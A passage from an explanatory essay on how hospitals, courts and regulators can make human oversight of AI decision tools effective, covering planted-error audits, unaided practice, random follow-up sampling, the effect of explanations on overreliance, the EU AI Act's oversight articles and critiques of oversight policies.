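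This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It also covers only known kinds of error, because a hospital cannot plant a type of hairline crack it has never heard of. Each planted case takes up the doctor's time, and the software has to withdraw the false reading before anyone treats a patient based on it.

### Practising without the system

Regular unaided work should help reviewers keep the skills they need, if disuse erodes them. Doctors in Poland did worse at unaided colonoscopies after they began using AI, which suggests that the problem is worth guarding against. Aviation offers evidence about which skills to practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of its position, deciding what to do next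 and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, doctors should practise making whole diagnoses, not only finding lines on an image.

Neither study tested whether scheduled practice prevents the decline. Practising without the system can also harm patients if the system is good. If a colonoscopy tool provides the 8.1-point benefit found in trials, switching it off in one examination out of ten would leave about eight more patients per 1,000 with undetected growths. Doctors who read X-rays could avoid this harm by practising on old images whose outcomes the hospital already knows.

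### Following up a random sample

A hospital that investigates only complaints and overrides will not learn about errors that the doctor and the program both missed. It can find some of them by choosing approved readings at random and checking what happened to the patients. A second doctor could examine each of these patients some weeks later without seeing the original reading.

Suppose 3.5% of approved readings are wrong. A sample of 200 would contain about seven errors, which would put the error rate between roughly 1% and 6%. A sample of 2,000 would narrow this to between about 2.7% and 4.3%, but would require ten times as many follow-up examinations. Random sampling therefore takes many examinations when errors are rare. But it can expose a mistake that everyone in the hospital shares, provided the follow-up uses new evidence, such as a scan or the patient's recovery.

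A court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It could estimate this by randomly releasing or detaining some borderline defendants, but many people would object to jailing anyone at random. It could more easily defend releasing a random few of those it would otherwise have jailed, though some might commit crimes.

### When explanations help

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can judge a system's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was correct. The tasks included classifying reviews and answering law school admission test questions. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, especially if checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task.

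Explanations help reviewers more when they make an AI's answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system's help. On difficult mazes, explanations that were easy to verify made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

When an X-ray program reports a fracture, it can draw a box around the area for the doctor to check. When it reports no fracture, it has nothing to mark, and the doctor must search the whole image. Explanations therefore help her least with missed fractures, the errors that send injured patients home.

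### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

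These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission, most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 or August 2027. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems, such as medical devices, covered by the product laws in Annex I.

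Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Faulty recommendations misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A guide from SAIG recommends other measures besides awareness training, including periodic reviews of cases where staff did not follow the system. To detect complacency, an organisation would also have to review cases where staff followed the system.

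In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it may make matters worse by reassuring the public and letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

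Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. But an agency introducing a new system may have little evidence about how its staff will use it. The override study needed more than three years of decisions and outcomes. A trial period could supply such evidence, provided the agency agreed beforehand to withdraw the system or change the review if the results were poor.

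There are also reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. A defendant may want a judge who can hear his side and answer for the decision, even if software would predict his behaviour better. Defendants in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied got little of this benefit either, because hearings usually lasted less than five minutes and judges generally made their decisions before the hearing began.
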